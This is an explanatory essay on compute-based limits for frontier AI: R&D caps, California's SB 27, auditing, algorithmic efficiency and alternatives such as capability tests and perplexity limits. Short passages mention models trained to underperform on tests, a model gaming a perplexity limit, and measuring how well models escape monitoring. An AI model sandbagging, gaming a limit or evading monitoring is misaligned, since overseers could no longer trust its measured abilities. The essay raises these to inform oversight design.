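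The case against a six-month pause in training depends on timing. felipecalerof argues that preparation is most useful shortly before a dangerous ability arrives, when researchers can study systems similar to the ones they fear. A pause before that period only postpones it. Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, and companies can use all the improvements at once when it ends. People who study AI policy call this accumulated potential an overhang. A long slowdown through the critical period would give more useful time than an early pause.

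An R&D cap creates its own overhang, because a company can move chips from serving customers back to research as soon as the cap ends. A cap on each company also restrains only the leaders, so their rivals can catch up. That leaves more companies near the frontier, and published research spreads among all of them.

### Separating research from serving customers

Reinforcement learning makes it difficult for auditors to distinguish computing used for training from computing used to serve customers. Generating practice solutions for training may involve the same model and the same arithmetic as generating answers for customers. Auditors can sometimes use power readings and network traffic to tell training from inference, but both of these tasks are inference. They differ only in who receives the text and what the company does with it.

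The auditor could start from the company's own records, since AI companies closely track how their chips are used. As a rough check, felipecalerof suggests subtracting computing for customers from total computing, which should leave the amount used for research. But if customers use 70% of the chips and the auditor's estimate of that share is off by five percentage points, the estimate for research is off by a sixth. A company could also label research as inference, or move it to a subsidiary, so the rule would have to add up the computing of related companies. For unclear cases, felipecalerof suggests counting any computing that the company controls and whose results help its R&D.

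AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes minimum shares of computing for other uses instead of a direct cap on research. Companies would have to use at least, for example, 70% of their computing for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors would only have to confirm that the customers were real and that the company had published the safety work. They would not have to decide whether an experiment counts as safety research, because a company that used the safety share to improve its models would pay the whole cost and, by publishing, share the results with its competitors.

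This version also has loopholes. An outside firm could rent the model, use it to generate training data and sell that data to the developer, or the developer could train on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would ban both and give auditors the same access as trusted employees.

Companies have begun to allow some outside scrutiny. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its computing and announces plans to bring in outside evaluators. The public may not see all the evidence these evaluators use. For an earlier report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR examined internal evidence and published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,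 to avoid helping competitors. An auditor of a computing cap might need to publish only one percentage, which is less sensitive, but outsiders would have to take that number on trust.

### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that would cap computing for AI research. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the bill would require large developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide computing between reducing risks, R&D and serving customers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that from April 2027 the largest developers could use no more than a set percentage of their computing for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill doesn't yet give the percentage. It covers companies that spent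 over $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

A cap set as a percentage of a developer's total computing does not go out of date when chips get faster, but it lets a developer that doubles its chips also double its experiments. An absolute cap would prevent this.

The percentage also depends on how the developer counts operations, and the bill leaves that choice to the developer. Suppose a company does research on 100,000 H100s and serves customers with 44,000 B300s:

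| Peak speed counted | Research (H100s), FLOP/s | Customers (B300s), FLOP/s | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit for both | 9.9 × 10^19 | 9.9 × 10^19 | 50% |
| Each chip's fastest format | 2.0 × 10^20 | 5.9 × 10^20 | 25% |

The second method halves the company's research share without moving any jobs. Lifland and colleagues point out more generally that developers can pick the method and the assignment of chips that give the lowest figure. Specifying one precision, or using TPP as the export rules do, would remove most of this freedom.

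They also object that independent checks of the reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and that the regulator could not audit companies itself before then. They advised one of the bill's sponsors and support it anyway, hoping that it could gain a year or so, though they call that quite optimistic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, also endorses the bill but would not have a year earlier, for fear that the state would carry it out badly or too aggressively. IFP, a Washington think tank, accepts the need for some preparation but warns that researchers do not yet understand how much automated research would speed up AI, and that slowing progress could delay new medicines and economic growth.

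### How fast algorithms improve

Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit because they let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

The gain for recent language models seems much larger. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the training computing needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. They first had to compare models that had taken different tests. They assumed that each model has a capability C and each test has a difficulty D and a steepness α, all on one scale, so that

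score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. They fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests.

They then separated the effect of more computing from that of better algorithms:

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is the number of operations in training, k is how much capability rises with extra computing, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in one generation share the same training methods. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the operations needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

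e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The uncertainty is very large, mainly because k is based on only twelve models. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly gain, while Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain. The full range is from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

Suppose that training a certain model within a month takes a cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s. At a sixfold yearly gain, the speed needed two years later is

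10^20 / 6^2 ≈ 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s

The table repeats this calculation across the range, with the number of H100s that reach each speed at their 16-bit peak.

| Yearly gain | Speed needed after two years (FLOP/s) | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^20 | 101,000 |
| Fourfold | 6.3 × 10^18 | 6,300 |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^18 | 2,800 |
| Twentyfold | 2.5 × 10^17 | 250 |
| Fiftyfold | 4 × 10^16 | 40 |

At the central estimate, a government would have to halve its ceiling about every four and a half months to keep the same model out of reach. The export thresholds of the 1990s rose instead. A government also could not know in advance how fast to lower the ceiling, because the range of estimates runs from a large industrial site to five servers.

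A single yearly rate may also misdescribe the gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In an invented example, a method saves about 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. If this is typical, gains measured at the frontier overstate how quickly small clusters catch up, and the lower rows of the table are too pessimistic for a regulator. Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate at every scale because they had too little data to test that assumption.

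### What Anthropic disclosed

Better algorithms let developers train more capable models without reaching a compute threshold that governments already use, according to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The Biden order set that figure as its reporting threshold in 2023, when no published model had reached it. Three years later, developers would still not have had to report some models that were better than any from 2023.

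According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the company has clarified that the figure includes both reinforcement learning and the first phase of training. A reply points out that the word "most" allows for the largest models having used more. The disclosure shows that a threshold of 10^26 misses some very capable models, but not that the best ones take little computing to train.

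凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. He expects this threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that 10^25 is about a hundredth of what leading models use and would burden smaller developers. Kaplan's figures, published four days after Sacks spoke, suggest that the gap is much smaller for many Claude models. The threshold could still burden small companies, since the cost of reaching 10^25 keeps falling.

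Progress may also have sped up since Ho and colleagues collected their data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that a measure of how badly OpenAI's models predict text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. More computing and better algorithms both lower this measure, so it does not show by itself how fast efficiency is now improving.

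### Why the gain may not apply to running models

The sixfold estimate is for training, whereas Aguirre's ceiling applies to running systems. Both training and running a model require an amount of computation that depends on its number of parameters, but training also depends on the amount of training text, and running depends on the number of tokens the model reads and writes.

A method that gets the same ability from a sixth of the training text cuts the computation for training to a sixth but doesn't change the computation needed to run the model. Using a sixth of the parameters reduces both. Teaching a model to reason at length may reduce training computation but make each answer ten times longer, which takes ten times as much computation to produce.

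Reasoning models account for part of the progress that Ho and colleagues measured, so some of the sixfold gain may come from moving computation from training to inference. But they excluded models trained on the outputs of larger ones, a technique that can greatly reduce the computation needed to run a capable model. The computation needed to run a model of given ability could fall faster or slower than the computation needed to train it, so the figure of 2.8 × 10^18 is not enough to predict how long a ceiling on running systems would last. Aguirre concedes in any case that rapid gains would soon make such a ceiling useless.

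### The incentive to economise

A legal limit could speed up gains in efficiency. Developers already try to use less computing to save money, but under a cap, efficiency would become the only legal way to build more capable systems. Restrictions on links between chips had a similar effect on DeepSeek, whose engineers wrote software to work around them.

Besides capping computing, SB 27 would make developers wait before using a new model for their own research, but it exempts models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a new model just under that threshold would match a nine-month-old model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers could avoid much of the delay by using small, recent models. Lifland and colleagues consider this one of the bill's two main weaknesses and want the exemption removed or revised.

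Supporters of limits have three replies, the simplest of which is to revise the limits regularly. Under SB 27, a state office would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Quarterly changes could keep up with a sixfold yearly gain if officials cut the limit by more than a third each time. Anthropic's proposed change from 10^26 to 10^25 would offset about 15 months of progress at that rate. felipecalerof suggests setting a schedule in advance or using automatic triggers, because officials may decide too slowly.

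The main attraction of an R&D cap is that it also limits the research that produces algorithmic gains. It would slow algorithmic progress as well as training, so the ceiling would lose its value more slowly. The cap has the same weakness in a milder form, because better methods also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments under the same cap. But some ideas work only in large models. Researchers could not have discovered the value of long reasoning with a model as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, however many experiments they ran. A cap would restrict such large experiments most.

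The third reply is to pair computing limits with tests of what models can do. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure capabilities and tighten or loosen the computing shares accordingly. If a company found a way to make faster progress with 5% of its chips, officials should see it in the test results and could respond.

### Alternatives and what is hard to measure about them

Capability tests could replace computing thresholds. Epoch AI publishes an index, built with the method of Ho and colleagues, that combines many tests into one score. The score reflects progress from any source, so a developer could not avoid a limit by reaching the same capability with fewer operations. But a single score hides differences between models, such as whether one is strong in programming but weak with images, and it depends on how much computing the model may use during the test. In simulations,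 the index detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised false alarms in 38% of the cases where nothing had changed.

Developers might train a model to do badly on the tests that matter. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could catch this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and looking for hidden ability. Tests also require a finished or partly trained model, whereas a company can estimate its computing before training begins.

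OpenAI's chief scientist favours a measure taken during the first phase of training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its logarithm, called the loss, is

loss = average of −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models.

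The loss is hard to compare between companies because they divide text into tokens differently (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models give a sentence the same probability, and −ln of that probability is 12. If one model splits the sentence into 16 tokens, its loss is 0.75. If the other uses 20 tokens, its loss is 0.6. A minimum allowed loss of 0.7 would permit the first model and ban the second, although both predict the sentence equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this.

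Deliberate manipulation is a harder problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its loss is infinite and it complies with any perplexity limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would do some good and that others could improve it over time.

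Loss also doesn't measure what models learn later through reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, from Kaplan's data, that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which carries its own safety risks. Anthropic would instead combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they can escape monitoring and how much of the company's research AI already does.

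The AI Futures Project suggests a different rule, which would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. A model's age is easy to record, and the rule would have the most effect when AI does most of the research. Auditors would still have to decide which tasks count as AI research, and it may be unclear whether a programmer's request to fix some code does.

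In the long run, the group would prefer to limit risk directly. Independent assessors with access to each company would estimate its chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, perhaps around 1% a month. A company could then move faster when it had good safety measures, which a fixed limit on computing does not allow. But nobody can check such an estimate against a record of past catastrophes, companies would press the assessors for lower figures, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked.
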